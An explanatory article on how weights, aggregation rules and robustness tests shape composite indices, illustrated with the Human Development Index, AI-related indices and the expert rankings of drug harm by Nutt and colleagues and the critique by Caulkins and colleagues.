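In the 2009 Human Development Index, enrolment had a third of the weight of GDP per head but almost the same influence. The index's four criteria correlated with one another at 0.70 to 0.81, so each ranked the countries in much the same way, and Paruolo and colleagues call the weights "little more than cosmetic". The squared correlation between the income score and the index was 0.85, so a system that scored countries on income alone would have correlated with the index at 0.92. In the Sustainable Society Index, some criteria correlated negatively with one another, so they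 partly cancelled out when added, and one of the two criteria with the largest weight had almost no influence.

The comparison is rough because S grows with the square of a weight. When criteria are uncorrelated and standardised, doubling a criterion's weight quadruples its influence, so the comparison would show a gap even if nothing had gone wrong. But this doesn't explain the two largest gaps. The two sustainability criteria had equal weights, and comparing influence with squared weights would make the 2009 Human Development Index look worse.

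*Purely analytic composites* (Beauducel and Kock, 2026) gives a formula for weighting standardised criteria so that each has the influence the index's builders intend. The formula multiplies the inverse of the correlation matrix by the square roots of the intended shares of influence. In the harm index, equal influence requires weights of about 0.26 for deaths, 0.26 for admissions and 0.47 for cost.

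Often, though, the answer includes negative weights, so a country would lose points for doing better. Paruolo and colleagues found this in four of the five linear indices they tested. Becker and colleagues also found it in the Resource Governance Index, which rates how openly countries manage oil, gas and mining. Its builders gave reporting practices a weight of 0.40, but reporting's share of the total influence was 0.30. Raising that share to 0.40 and setting each of the others at 0.20 required weights of 1.30 on reporting and −0.46 on safeguards. In the Good Country Index, international peace and security had a weight of one seventh but only 1.7% of the influence, because it correlated negatively with the other six criteria. Becker and colleagues suggest using such calculations to learn about an index and advise against applying the new weights blindly.

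A more basic reason for caution is that changing the weights to fix their influence also changes the exchange rates. With weights of 0.26 on deaths and 0.47 on economic cost, one standard deviation of cost becomes as bad as 1.8 standard deviations of deaths. Beauducel and Kock find it hard to see why anyone would let correlations in the data interfere with weights chosen in advance. Their complaint is fair if the experts meant their weights as shares of influence. But if the experts had considered the trade and judged a standard deviation of each equally bad, equal weights already express their view, and the unequal influence only reflects the drugs being scored. Correlations also depend on which drugs are on the list, so if the weights are adjusted for them, adding a drug could change how many deaths offset a given cost.

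### Compensation

With a fixed exchange rate, a good score on one criterion can always make up for a bad score on another. This is called compensation, and the aggregation rule determines how much of it an index allows. Suppose a wellbeing index gives health and education equal weights. One country scores 90 on health and 10 on education, and another scores 45 on both. The arithmetic mean ranks the first country higher, at 50 against 45, but the geometric mean ranks it lower, at √(90 × 10) = 30 against √(45 × 45) = 45.

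Both rules belong to a family of means with one adjustable number, p:

M = (Σ wₖxₖᵖ)^(1/p), where Σ wₖ = 1

The arithmetic mean has p = 1, and the geometric mean is the limit as p approaches 0. The lower p is, the more the mean depends on an item's worst score. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues show that making up for a small loss on criterion j takes (wⱼ/wₖ)(xₖ/xⱼ)^(1−p) points on criterion k per point lost. The next table gives this exchange rate for the uneven country.

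| Rule | Country with 90 and 10 | Country with 45 and 45 | Health points that offset one education point in the uneven country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic mean (p = 2) | 64 | 45 | 0.11 |
| Arithmetic mean (p = 1) | 50 | 45 | 1 |
| Geometric mean (p → 0) | 30 | 45 | 9 |
| Harmonic mean (p = −1) | 18 | 45 | 81 |
| Minimum (p → −∞) | 10 | 45 | No number is enough |

Da Silva Vieira and colleagues call the arithmetic mean fully compensatory, the geometric and harmonic means partially compensatory, and the minimum non-compensatory. The weights are equal under all four rules, so how far a high health score can offset a low education score also depends on the aggregation rule.

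The rule may matter less in practice than this example suggests. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues ranked ten invented countries on five criteria and found a Spearman correlation of 0.97 between the arithmetic and geometric rankings. Even ranking countries by their lowest score gave a correlation of 0.88 with the arithmetic ranking. The choice of rule mattered most for countries with very uneven scores.

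The case for the geometric mean comes from indexes of wellbeing, where a low score is bad, and it doesn't carry over to an index of harm. A drug that scored 90 on mortality and 10 on dependence would come out less harmful than one that scored 45 on both, and a drug with a zero on any criterion would score zero overall, whatever its other scores. A panel that wanted one severe harm to dominate the score would need a mean with p above 1, such as the quadratic mean.

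Builders who want their weights to mean importance can instead follow Munda and Nardo's recommendation to use rules that compare items in pairs and treat each weight as a number of votes. If health has a weight of 0.6, the country with 90 and 10 beats the country with 45 and 45 because it scores higher on health, which has more votes. It would also win with 46 and 0, because the size of a lead doesn't matter. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues found that an unweighted rule of this kind ranked one of their invented countries sixth out of ten, although it was the worst on both environmental criteria.

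### The condition that a weighted sum requires

A weighted sum gives an item the same number of points for a score of 80 on dependence whatever its other scores are. This makes sense only if people's judgements work the same way. For an index with three or more criteria, the condition is mutual preferential independence, which means that if two items have the same scores on some criteria, the comparison between them must depend only on the criteria where they differ.

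People's preferences often don't meet conditions of this kind. Morton (2017), in *Multiattribute value elicitation*, gives the example of a house buyer who values extra space in a cheap house, because there is money left over to host parties. In an expensive house, the extra space only means more cleaning. An index that gives floor space a fixed number of points can't represent this buyer's preferences.

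In *Basing drug scheduling decisions on scientific ranking of harmfulness*, Caulkins, Reuter and Coulson raise several objections to ranking drugs by harm, one of which is that drugs fail the condition too. They imagine a substance that scores 100 on dependence and 0 on everything else. People would keep taking it, but it would do them no harm, so it would be "like water". A very dangerous substance that nobody wants to take would be like arsenic, and would also be of little concern. The serious problem is a substance that both harms people and keeps them taking it.

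A third criterion gives a sharper test. Suppose substance P scores 80 on dependence and 0 on cost to others, while substance Q scores 0 on dependence and 20 on cost to others. Both have the same score for harm to the user. If that score is 0, Q seems worse, because P is a harmless habit. If it is 70, P seems worse, because it keeps people taking something that damages them. A weighted sum can't reproduce this reversal. It adds the same points for harm to the user to both substances, so whichever scores higher overall in the first case also scores higher in the second.

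How serious this is depends on why dependence matters. If it matters only because it leads people to keep using a harmful drug, a weighted sum is the wrong formula. But Caulkins and colleagues describe addiction as a distinct harm elsewhere in the article. Someone who thinks being unable to stop is bad in itself would give P some points for dependence even if P did no other damage, and might then put P ahead of Q in both cases. The choice of substances also matters, because recreational drugs aren't much like water or arsenic, and a weighted sum could still rank them reasonably well.

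A panel could check this while eliciting weights by having its members value the swing from no dependence to the highest level twice, first for an otherwise harmless drug and then for an otherwise very harmful one. If the two answers differ a lot relative to the other swings, a single weight for dependence can't represent both.

The natural reply to Caulkins and colleagues is that the panel should use a better formula. Health economists already multiply the length of a life by its quality to calculate quality-adjusted life years. Morton explains that adding the two would give points for good health to a life extension of zero length. Multiplying dependence by harm to the user would likewise give zero for both water and arsenic.

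Multiplication gets awkward when there are many criteria and some scores are zero. A more flexible formula is the Choquet integral, which Corrente, Garcia-Bernabeu and colleagues (2019), in *Robust measurement of innovation performances in Europe*, used to rank European countries. In its simpler form, it adds a term for each pair of criteria to the weighted sum:

I = Σ mₖxₖ + Σ mⱼₖ min(xⱼ, xₖ)

The second sum covers every pair of criteria and multiplies the pair's value, mⱼₖ, by the lower of its two scores. Suppose dependence and harm to the user each have a value of 0.1, and the pair has a value of 0.8. The water-like and arsenic-like substances then each score 10 overall, and a drug with 60 on both criteria scores 60 overall. An equally weighted sum would give 50, 50 and 60.

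Caulkins and colleagues accept that richer models exist, but say these are harder to elicit and interpret and may not be practical for making policy. The Choquet formula, for example, needs one value for each criterion and one for each pair, so the 16 criteria of the 2010 British ranking would need 16 + 120 = 136 values. Corrente and colleagues consider it meaningless to ask experts for so many numbers directly, especially since it is hard to say what each one means. Instead, they ask experts which of two items is better or which of two criteria is more important, and infer the values from the answers.

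## When a ranking survives a change of weights

Some comparisons in an index don't depend on the weights. We can add a fourth substance, D, to the invented drug table, with scores of 30 for mortality, 40 for dependence and 10 for economic cost. Substance A scores 100, 50 and 20 on the same criteria, so it ranks as more harmful than D under any non-negative weights. A dominates D, meaning it scores at least as high on every criterion and higher on at least one.

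Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2009), in *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, prove that only dominance guarantees that a pair keeps its order under every possible set of weights. Some sets put all the weight on one criterion, so if D beat A on even one criterion, some weights would put D ahead of A. Comparing two items criterion by criterion is therefore enough to show whether any weights could reverse their order. B also dominates D, but A scores highest on mortality, B on cost and C on dependence, so some weights can reverse the order of any two of those three.

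Dominance depends only on which item scores higher on each criterion, so converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, or income to its logarithm, can't affect it. Replacing the arithmetic mean with the geometric or quadratic mean can't put D above A either, because those means never fall when a score rises.

### Break-even weights and robust pairs

When neither item dominates, the break-even weight is the weight at which the two swap places. With weights w₁ on mortality, w₂ on dependence and w₃ on economic cost, A's lead over B is

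lead = 60w₁ − 10w₂ − 80w₃

because A scores 60 points more than B on mortality, 10 fewer on dependence and 80 fewer on cost. The original weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 give a lead of 11. Now keep dependence at 0.3 and move weight from mortality to cost, so that w₃ = 0.7 − w₁. The lead becomes 140w₁ − 59, which is zero when w₁ is 0.42. B overtakes A once mortality's weight falls below 0.42 and cost's weight rises above 0.28.

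The break-even weight depends on which other weights fall as cost's rises. If the weights on mortality and dependence shrink in proportion, cost's weight has to reach 0.30 before B overtakes A. An analyst who reports a break-even weight should also report how the other weights move, so that readers can compare it with the weights they would choose. For example, someone who would give dependence 0.3 and cost 0.35 can then tell that they disagree with the published order of A and B.

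A pair is robust if its order is the same under every set of weights in a stated range. In a revised version of the paper, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) define the range by mixing the original weights, w⁰, with any other weights, w:

(1 − ε)w⁰ + εw, with ε between 0 and 1

An ε of 0 allows only the original weights, and an ε of 1 allows any weights. With three equal weights and an ε of 0.25, each weight can vary between 0.25 and 0.50. Because the lead is a weighted sum, its lowest value is at a corner of the range, where all of the added weight goes to one criterion. With three criteria, the analyst only has to check three corners.

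The largest ε at which a pair keeps its order measures how robust it is:

r = L / (L + M)

L is the lead under the original weights, and M is the other item's largest lead on any single criterion. If the other item leads on none, r is 1. For A and B, L is 11 and M is 80, so r is 11/91, or 0.12. This is the same turning point as before, since cutting every weight by 12% and giving the freed weight to cost raises cost's weight from 0.20 to 0.30.

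The next table shows three pairs of countries from the Human Development Index for 2004, when it was still an arithmetic mean with equal weights.

| Pair, with the higher-ranked country first | Health | Education | Standard of living | Lead | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia and Sweden | 0.925, 0.922 | 0.993, 0.982 | 0.954, 0.949 | 0.006 | 1.00 |
| Ireland and Canada | 0.882, 0.919 | 0.990, 0.970 | 0.995, 0.959 | 0.006 | 0.14 |
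| Iceland and United States | 0.931, 0.875 | 0.981, 0.971 | 0.968, 0.999 | 0.012 | 0.28 |

The published scores alone don't show whether a country's lead would survive a change of weights. Australia leads Sweden by the same margin as Ireland leads Canada. No weights can put Sweden above Australia, but raising health's weight from 0.33 to 0.43 puts Canada above Ireland. Iceland's lead over the United States is twice as large as Australia's over Sweden, but much less secure.

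The corner rule also applies to a panel of experts. If A ranks above B under each expert's own weights, A also ranks above B under any average of those weights. With ten experts, an analyst can find the pairs on which they all agree by calculating ten indices, provided the panel has published each expert's weights as well as the average.

### Correlated criteria

For several well-known indices, Foster and colleagues counted the pairs whose order no set of weights could reverse. The Environmental Performance Index appears three times because its builders publish it at different levels of detail, all of which give the same ranking under the original weights.

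| Index | Countries | Criteria | Pairs that no weights can reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Development Index, 2004 | 177 | 3 | 69.8% |
| Environmental Performance Index, 2008 | 149 | 2 | 47.4% |
| Index of Economic Freedom, 2008 | 157 | 10 | 6.5% |
| Environmental Performance Index, 2008 | 149 | 6 | 4.2% |
| Environmental Performance Index, 2008 | 149 | 10 | 1.5% |

This is a severe test, because it allows weights that leave health and education out of an index of development entirely. With an ε of 0.25, the share of robust pairs in the Human Development Index rises to 91.8%.

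The indices differ in how many pairs keep their order when the weights change, mainly because their criteria correlate to different degrees. With two criteria, a pair keeps its order under any weights exactly when both criteria rank it the same way. The share of such pairs is (τ + 1)/2, where τ is Kendall's tau between the two criteria. The two parts of the Environmental Performance Index have a tau of −0.053, so the share is 47.4%. With more than two criteria, applying the formula to the lowest tau between any two of them gives only an upper limit. For the Human Development Index, the lowest tau is 0.55, so the share is at most 78%.

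Adding criteria reduces the share of country pairs whose order survives a change of weights, because the criteria can disagree. If ten criteria were unrelated, one country would beat the other on all ten in only 1 pair out of 512. But copying a criterion and splitting its weight between the copies would leave every pair as robust as before.

When weights can vary only within a narrower range, a stronger correlation between criteria doesn't always make a ranking more robust. Foster and colleagues give an example with four items and two criteria. Rearranging the scores so that the criteria correlate more strongly raises the number of pairs that no weights can reverse from two to three. But in the narrower range set by an ε of 0.4, the number of robust pairs falls from four to three, because the rearrangement also brings one item's total closer to the totals of two others.

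A ranking that survives a change of weights is weak evidence that the index's builders chose good weights. If all the criteria ranked countries identically, every set of weights would give the same ranking, including absurd ones, and so would any single criterion. Income alone nearly reproduced the ranking in the 2009 Human Development Index. Disputes about weights matter most when an index's criteria measure different things, but the ranking from such an index is also the least likely to survive a change of weights.

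### Drawing weights at random

Checking pairs shows only whether a reversal is possible. Analysts use simulation to estimate how much of the range of weights would produce one. They draw a set of weights at random, calculate the index, record every item's rank and repeat this thousands of times. The simplest summary is each item's range of ranks, such as 3rd to 8th. Analysts can also use the same draws to recalculate an AI system's agreement with the index under each set of weights.

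Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis keeps more of the information. For each item, it gives the share of draws of weights in which the item takes each rank, called the rank acceptability index. It also gives how often the item beats each other item, and the average weights in the draws that put it first. The next table shows these results for the three invented substances when every set of weights is equally likely, with the average weights listed in the order mortality, dependence and cost.

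| Substance | First | Second | Third | Average weights when first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 34% | 44% | 21% | 0.59, 0.26, 0.15 |
| B | 54% | 42% | 5% | 0.21, 0.29, 0.50 |
| C | 12% | 14% | 74% | 0.13, 0.76, 0.10 |

A ranks first under the original weights, but B ranks first in more than half of the draws. The last column shows what someone would typically have to value for each substance to rank worst.

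These percentages depend on the range of weights the analyst draws from. Suppose everyone agrees that mortality matters at least as much as dependence, and dependence at least as much as cost, but not on the exact weights. If the analyst draws only weights that follow that order, A ranks above B in 96% of draws, compared with 37% when any weights are allowed.

Two analysts could both say that they drew the weights at random and still run very different tests, because some methods of drawing produce uneven weights far more often than others. One common method draws a number between 0 and 1 for each criterion and divides each number by their total, which tends to produce fairly even weights. With seven criteria, this method gives one criterion more than half of the total weight in only 1 draw out of 720. A method that makes every set of weights summing to 1 equally likely does so in about 1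 draw out of 9.

### Tracing movement to its cause

Weights are only one of the choices behind a ranking. *Uncertainty and sensitivity analysis techniques as tools for the quality assessment* (Saisana, Saltelli and Tarantola, 2005) proposes two kinds of analysis for composite indices. Uncertainty analysis varies the builders' choices and measures how much the results move. Sensitivity analysis then measures how much of that movement comes from each choice.

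Variance-based sensitivity analysis does this with S, the measure of effective influence from the previous section. Here S measures how much a choice influences any result of interest, such as a country's rank, instead of how much a criterion influences the index. In a small example, the result is A's lead over B, and the builders choose between two sets of weights and two aggregation rules.

| Weights | Arithmetic mean | Quadratic mean |
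|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 11 | 14 |
| 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 | −31 | −26 |

The variance of the four leads is 422. Averaged over the two aggregation rules, A's lead is 12.5 with the top row's weights and −28.3 with the bottom row's, and the variance of those two averages is 418. S is therefore 418/422, or 0.99, for the choice of weights, and the same calculation gives 0.01 for the aggregation rule.

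In larger analyses, the values of S often sum to well below 1. The remainder comes from interactions, where one choice matters more in combination with another. A choice's total effect is its own share plus these interactions. Analysts have to vary all the choices together to find interactions, since changing one at a time misses them.

S also depends on the alternatives in the analysis. If the second set of weights had been 0.48, 0.30 and 0.22, the same aggregation rule would have accounted for much more of the variance.

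### How wide a range to allow

A test covers only the weights the analyst tries, and almost any ranking will pass if the range is narrow enough. *The Sentience Readiness Index* (Rost, 2026) scores 31 jurisdictions, mostly countries, on how prepared they are for the possibility of sentient AI. Two of its six categories, policy environment and professional readiness, are weighted 20% each, and the other four 15% each. Rost varied the two larger weights by 5 percentage points, and the new rankings all had a Spearman correlation above 0.99 with the original. Equal weights gave a correlation of 0.995.

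But equal weights would be 16.7% each, so the original weights were nearly equal and neither change was large. The categories also all correlate positively, at 0.42 to 0.88, which makes the ranking hard to change. The result shows that small changes to these weights hardly affect the ranking, but it doesn't show that the ranking would hold for someone who thinks a category deserves twice its current weight.

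Wider ranges of weights can produce very different rankings. In *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices*, Campello, Pelegrina and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the 2023 Global AI Index, in which the news organisation Tortoise ranks 62 countries by AI capacity. The weights of its seven criteria run from 0.04 for government strategy to 0.26 for research. The researchers drew weights at random and ranked one country above another if it scored higher in more than half of the draws. They then repeated this using only weights that kept the criteria in Tortoise's order of importance. The United States, China and Singapore stayed in the top three both times, but most of the countries below them changed position.

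| Country | Tortoise's rank | Rank with any weights | Rank with weights in Tortoise's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Canada | 5 | 6 | 7 |
| South Korea | 6 | 4 | 9 |
| Israel | 7 | Below 10 | 5 |
| Germany | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Switzerland | 9 | Below 10 | 6 |

South Korea rose two places in one test and fell three in the other. Across all 62 countries, about 30% of country pairs were in the opposite order from Tortoise's ranking when any weights were allowed, and 26% were when the weights had to stay in the same order as Tortoise's weights.

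Correlations between the criteria probably explain much of this. Talent, development, research and commercial ventures correlate with one another at 0.63 to 0.86, so moving weight among them changes the ranking little. Moving weight from these four to the other three criteria, which are less closely related to them, changes it a lot. Tortoise gives those three 0.21 of the total weight, but they get about 0.43 on average when all seven weights are drawn from the same random distribution.

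Campello and colleagues describe their own rankings as more robust than Tortoise's because they lie closer, on average, to the simulated rankings. But they built their rankings from those same simulations, so this closeness is unsurprising. Drawing the weights freely also discards information about data quality. Tortoise had lowered the weights of some criteria because their data were patchy, and a random draw can give those criteria a large weight again.

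Someone has to decide which weights are reasonable. Seth and McGillivray assume that people have agreed on a minimum and a maximum weight for each criterion. This makes the range explicit, but people may find it as hard to agree on these limits as on the weights themselves. Permanyer (2012), in *Uncertainty and robustness in composite indices rankings*, avoids settling on one range by measuring how quickly rankings diverge as the set of acceptable weights grows. Readers can then see how much people can disagree about the weights before a ranking changes substantially. The question of which range is reasonable also applies to the test that the 2010 British drug panel ran on its own weights.

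Analysts can also narrow a test after running it by publishing only some of the results. The Global Index on Responsible AI scores 135 countries on AI policy (weighted 0.6), civil society engagement (0.1) and enabling conditions (0.3). In *Global Index on Responsible AI*, Adeleke, Adams and colleagues (2026) report an audit that compared 47 versions of the ranking. Of these, 42 combined seven ways of normalising the data, three sets of weights (the index's own, equal and random) and two aggregation rules. The other five used ranks instead of scores.

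Equal weights changed countries' ranks more than random weights did, because the random weights stayed closer to the index's own. Using a geometric mean changed the ranks most, especially when combined with equal weights. The published rank ranges leave out every version with a geometric mean. They are based on 15 versions with arithmetic means and linear normalisation, and exclude each country's highest and lowest rank. Adeleke and colleagues explain that these versions match the index's method and are easier to interpret. The ranges reasonably show how much the ranking depends on details within the chosen method, but they understate the effect of choosing another method.

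Even these trimmed ranges can be wide. Norway is first throughout, but China, ranked 42nd, ranges from 40th to 72nd, and South Africa, ranked 77th, from 48th to 79th. Before trimming, about a third of countries moved by more than ten places.

### What a high correlation can hide

Most robustness tests report a correlation between the old ranking and the new one. The correlation averages over the whole list, and most pairs in a long list are so far apart that no plausible weights would reverse them, so it can stay high even when the order at the top changes. In a list of 20 drugs, reversing the order of the worst three leaves the Spearman correlation at 0.994, but a government that planned to act on those three in order would start with a different drug.

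In the 2026 review of wellbeing indices, Da Silva Vieira and colleagues ranked their ten invented countries by an equally weighted arithmetic mean and by 16 other methods. Thirteen of the 16 had correlations of 0.88 to 0.99 with the equally weighted mean. One of those 13 was also an arithmetic mean and changed only the weights, from 0.20 for each criterion to 0.30 for carbon emissions, 0.20 each for material use and life expectancy, and 0.15 each for education and income. Its correlation was 0.92, but the country ranked first under equal weights dropped to third.

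The two methods that took their weights from the data had much lower correlations, of 0.55 for principal components analysis and 0.56 for benefit of the doubt. Principal components analysis gave the environmental criteria negative weights because they correlated negatively with the social ones. As a result, a country that was the worst of the ten on both environmental criteria ranked first. Under benefit of the doubt, the country with the worst life expectancy, education and income tied for second. The remaining method, which compares countries in pairs, had a correlation of 0.75, or 0.90 when compared with an arithmetic mean that used the same weights. The countries in the review were designed to have extreme profiles, so these figures illustrate what can happen but not how often.

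Rost tested *The Sentience Readiness Index* with very different weights, giving 30% each to research environment and adaptive capacity and 10% to each of the other four categories. The correlation with the original ranking was still 0.957. But the index also sorts jurisdictions into tiers, such as "Minimally Prepared" for scores of 20 to 39, and 10 of the 31 changed tier. Applying these weights to the published category scores moves the Netherlands from 19th to 8th, because it scores 65 and 70 in the two categories with the most weight and no more than 25 in any other.

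Changing only the weights does not test the scores, which are also uncertain. Language models produced the initial scores, and Rost and advisers then reviewed them. The overall score for the Netherlands ranged from 30.4 to 50.3 across repeated rounds of scoring. That range of about 20 points is wider than the effect of the drastic change in weights, which adds about 15 points.

The top places in a ranking are often the least secure. In the Human Development Index for 2004, 69.8% of all pairs of countries kept their order under any weights, but only 4 of the 45 pairs among the top ten did. The leading countries had similar totals, so small differences between criteria could decide their order. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues recommend publishing each country's range of ranks alongside the correlation, which would show readers where the order is uncertain.

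## The expert rankings of drug harm and the dispute over them

The psychiatrist David Nutt and his colleagues have ranked drugs by harm twice in Britain, and researchers in Europe, Australia, New Zealand and North America have since repeated the exercise. For the first ranking, published in 2007, experts rated each drug from 0 (no risk) to 3 (extreme risk) on nine criteria. The researchers averaged the ratings, so every criterion had the same weight. Heroin came first, and khat, a stimulant leaf that people chew, came last.

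Critics questioned the choice of criteria and the equal weights. According to Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011), the Home Secretary, Alan Johnson, sacked Nutt as a drugs adviser in late 2009 for his views on drug harm and drug policy. Nutt then founded the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, which ran the second panel.

### The 2010 British panel

In 2009, the government's advisory council on drugs chose 16 criteria, nine for harm to the people who take a drug and seven for harm to others. *Drug harms in the UK* (Nutt, King and Phillips, 2010) describes the one-day workshop where committee members and two invited specialists scored 20 drugs on these criteria. On each criterion, the most harmful drug scored 100, and a drug half as harmful scored 50. The group decided the scores in open discussion, and members often revised their views after hearing from the others.

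The panel then used swing weighting to compare the worst drug on one criterion with the worst drug on another. Members considered both the size of each difference in harm and how much they cared about it. Among the physical harms to users, they gave the most weight to drug-related mortality, which includes deaths from lung cancer, HIV and road accidents. Drug-specific mortality, the risk that the dose itself kills, received 80% as much weight. The panel made similar comparisons within and between the other groups of criteria, then rescaled the weights to sum to 100.

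| Harm to users | Weight | Harm to others | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug-related mortality | 6.4 | Economic cost | 12.8 |
| Dependence | 5.7 | Injury | 11.5 |
| Drug-specific mental impairment | 5.7 | Crime | 10.2 |
| Drug-related mental impairment | 5.7 | Family adversities | 8.9 |
| Drug-specific mortality | 5.1 | Environmental damage | 3.8 |
| Loss of tangibles, such as income and housing | 4.5 | International damage | 3.8 |
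| Loss of relationships | 4.5 | Damage to the community | 3.2 |
| Drug-specific damage to health | 4.1 | | |
| Drug-related damage to health | 4.1 | | |
| Total | 46 | Total | 54 |

Economic cost, injury, crime and family adversities have 43.4 points between them, almost as many as all nine criteria for harm to users. Economic cost alone outweighs the two mortality criteria combined. This means the panel cared more about the gap between the drug with the highest economic cost and no cost than about the corresponding gaps in mortality. It doesn't mean the panel valued money above lives, because a swing weight depends on the size of the swing.

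Alcohol came first with 72 points, followed by heroin with 55, crack cocaine with 54 and methamphetamine with 33. Eight drugs scored 20 or more. The other twelve scored between 6 and 19, so small changes could reorder many of them. The scores had almost no relation to the drugs' legal classes in Britain, with a correlation of 0.04.

Nutt and colleagues checked some of the scores against outside data. For 12 substances, the scores for drug-specific mortality correlated at 0.66 with the ratio between a lethal dose and a usual one. For five drugs they correlated at 0.98 or more with British fatality statistics, and for another five the dependence scores correlated at 0.95 with an American survey. Five drugs is a very small sample, but the panel could have failed these tests. Nutt and colleagues acknowledge that no objective data can validate the weights in this way.

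Critics can also challenge scores with evidence. *Toward an Improved Multi-Criteria Drug Harm Assessment Process and Evidence-Based Drug Policies* describes the researcher Parrott's objections to the low ratings for ecstasy and khat in the 2007 ranking. Parrott pointed out that long-term khat chewing can lead to oral cancer and addiction, and that few people in Western countries use it, so the British experts may have known little about its effects.

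### The weights at which the order changes

Nutt and colleagues varied their weights and concluded that the model was "very stable". Heroin would replace alcohol in first place only if the weight on one of the mortality criteria rose by more than 15 points out of 100. Tobacco would come first only if drug-specific damage counted for slightly more than 70% of the total instead of about 4%. Crack would come first if harm to users counted for nearly 70% instead of 46%.

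A rise of 15 points would increase the weight on drug-specific mortality from 5% to more than 20%. Someone could reasonably think that a drug's power to kill its user should make up a fifth of its harm, and that person might rank heroin first. The ranking may therefore be open to dispute even though changing it could take a fourfold increase in one weight.

The published scores are enough to reconstruct the figure for crack and to test the rankings below first place. Each overall score is the sum of two weighted part-scores, one for harm to users and one for harm to others. Dividing the first by 0.46 and the second by 0.54 converts them back to scores out of 100.

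| Drug | Part-score, users | Part-score, others | Overall | Users, out of 100 | Others, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alcohol | 26 | 46 | 72 | 56.5 | 85.2 |
| Heroin | 34 | 21 | 55 | 73.9 | 38.9 |
| Crack | 37 | 17 | 54 | 80.4 | 31.5 |

Let u be the total weight on harm to users, and keep the criteria within each group in their original proportions. Alcohol and crack then tie when

56.5u + 85.2(1 − u) = 80.4u + 31.5(1 − u)

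which gives u = 53.7/77.6, or about 0.69. This matches the panel's "nearly 70%". The same calculation for heroin and crack gives 0.53. Alcohol's first place therefore survives an increase of 23 points in the weight on harm to users, but heroin's second place survives only 7. Someone who thinks that harm to users matters slightly more than harm to others, instead of slightly less, would probably put crack second.

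The part-scores are rounded to whole numbers, which matters most when two drugs have similar scores. Allowing for rounding, alcohol and crack could swap places at any point between 67% and 71%, and heroin and crack at any point from just above 46% to about 63%.

### Harm per user and total harm

Caulkins and colleagues published the best-known critique of the 2010 ranking. Besides objecting to how dependence combines with other harms, they argue that the overall score mixes two quantities, because the panel scored harm to users per person but scored most harms to others as national totals, which depend on how many people take the drug.

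They use tobacco and GHB, a sedative that some people take at parties, to illustrate the problem. The panel gave both drugs about 37 out of 100 for harm to users. For harm to others, tobacco scored 17 and GHB scored 2. The overall scores were 26 and 19, so tobacco was rated about a third more harmful. But Britain had 8.5 million smokers and only about 50,000 GHB users. If each user suffers equally, smokers as a group suffer 170 times as much harm as GHB users.

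This objection seems right. A person deciding whether to try a drug needs to know the harm per user, and a government needs to know the total harm, but a sum of the two gives neither. The objection also affects how to interpret alcohol's first place. On harm to users alone, alcohol ranked fourth, behind crack, heroin and methamphetamine. Its large lead on harm to others partly reflects how many people drink.

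Mixing per-user and national measures also makes the weights harder to interpret. To compare the swing in drug-related mortality with the swing in economic cost, a panellist had to weigh the shortening of one user's life against a cost to the whole country. Two panellists who cared equally about lives and money could still give different weights if only one of them considered the number of users.

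### Who should choose the weights

Caulkins and colleagues also object that scientists have no special authority over the weights. They argue that giving drug-specific mortality 80% of the weight of drug-related mortality is a value judgement, not a claim about numbers of deaths. The public can't simply delegate that judgement to experts whose values may differ from its own.

They overstate the point a little. A swing weight also reflects how much damage the worst drug does, a factual matter that experts are well placed to judge. If a deadlier drug arrives, the weight on mortality should rise even if nobody's values change. But expertise can't settle the other half of the panel's question, which was how much members cared about the difference. Nutt and colleagues write that weighting depends on judgement and is therefore best done by experts working towards consensus. That doesn't follow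 when the judgement is about values, though they do propose trying the weights of other groups, including the general public.

A further objection is that even a perfect ranking wouldn't measure how much harm a change in the law would add or remove, which is what governments need to know when they choose between policies. Alcohol may be the most harmful drug in Britain, but it doesn't follow that Britain should ban it. Banning every drug above a set score can also produce absurd results. On the 2010 scale, any threshold between 27 and 54 would ban crack but allow powder cocaine, which people can easily turn into crack.

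Some of the harms also come from the law. The panel's definition of economic cost includes police and prisons, and its "loss of tangibles" includes a criminal record. The rankings therefore can't show how harmful an illegal drug would be if it were legal, although people often cite them in arguments about legalisation.

Caulkins and colleagues would replace the single score with a "harm matrix" and leave the weighting to politicians. Each row is a drug in a particular context, and each column is a kind of harm. A row for heroin would show many overdose deaths but little organ damage, and one for tobacco would show few overdoses but hundreds of thousands of deaths from cancer and heart disease. A decision about a drug's legal status would need at least two rows for that drug, one under the present law and one projected under a different law. They also suggest comparing street heroin with heroin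 on prescription.

The matrix separates disagreements that a single score combines, but a politician who reads it must still decide how many overdoses are as bad as a given number of cancers. That tradeoff may never become public, whereas the British panel published its weights for anyone to dispute.

Nutt replied in the same journal with "Let not the best be the enemy of the good". According to Medical Xpress, he accepted that the 2007 model had flaws but defended it as the best analysis available, writing that it "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful". He also argued that every legal classification already reduces a drug's harms to one point on a scale, so politicians are used to working with such estimates.

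This is a reasonable defence of having some ranking, since a government that puts drugs in classes needs some way of ordering them, but it doesn't justify any particular set of weights. Caulkins and colleagues replied that if the public finds several dimensions hard to grasp, researchers should try to overcome that difficulty instead of accepting it. Two Canadian commentators, Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, sided with Nutt because they thought governments were ignoring the evidence altogether and would ignore a more complex ranking too.

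### Later panels and the number of users

Later panels kept most of the British method but dealt with the number of users in different ways. A European panel of 40 experts from 21 countries, which reported in 2015, again ranked alcohol, heroin and crack as the most harmful drugs.

For *The Australian drug harms ranking study* (2019), Bonomo, Norman and colleagues had 25 experts score 22 drugs at a workshop. The panel scored harm to users for an average user, explicitly ignoring the number of users. Alcohol ranked first with 77 points. The researchers then responded to Caulkins and colleagues with a second analysis, in which they multiplied each drug's scores for harm to users by the share of Australians who used it, rescaled the results and adjusted the weights to match.

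Alcohol stayed first, but much of the list changed. Cigarettes rose from fifth to second and cannabis from 13th to fourth. Fentanyls, very strong opioids that only about 0.1% of Australians used, fell from the top four to 17th. Few plausible changes to the weights would reorder the list that much.

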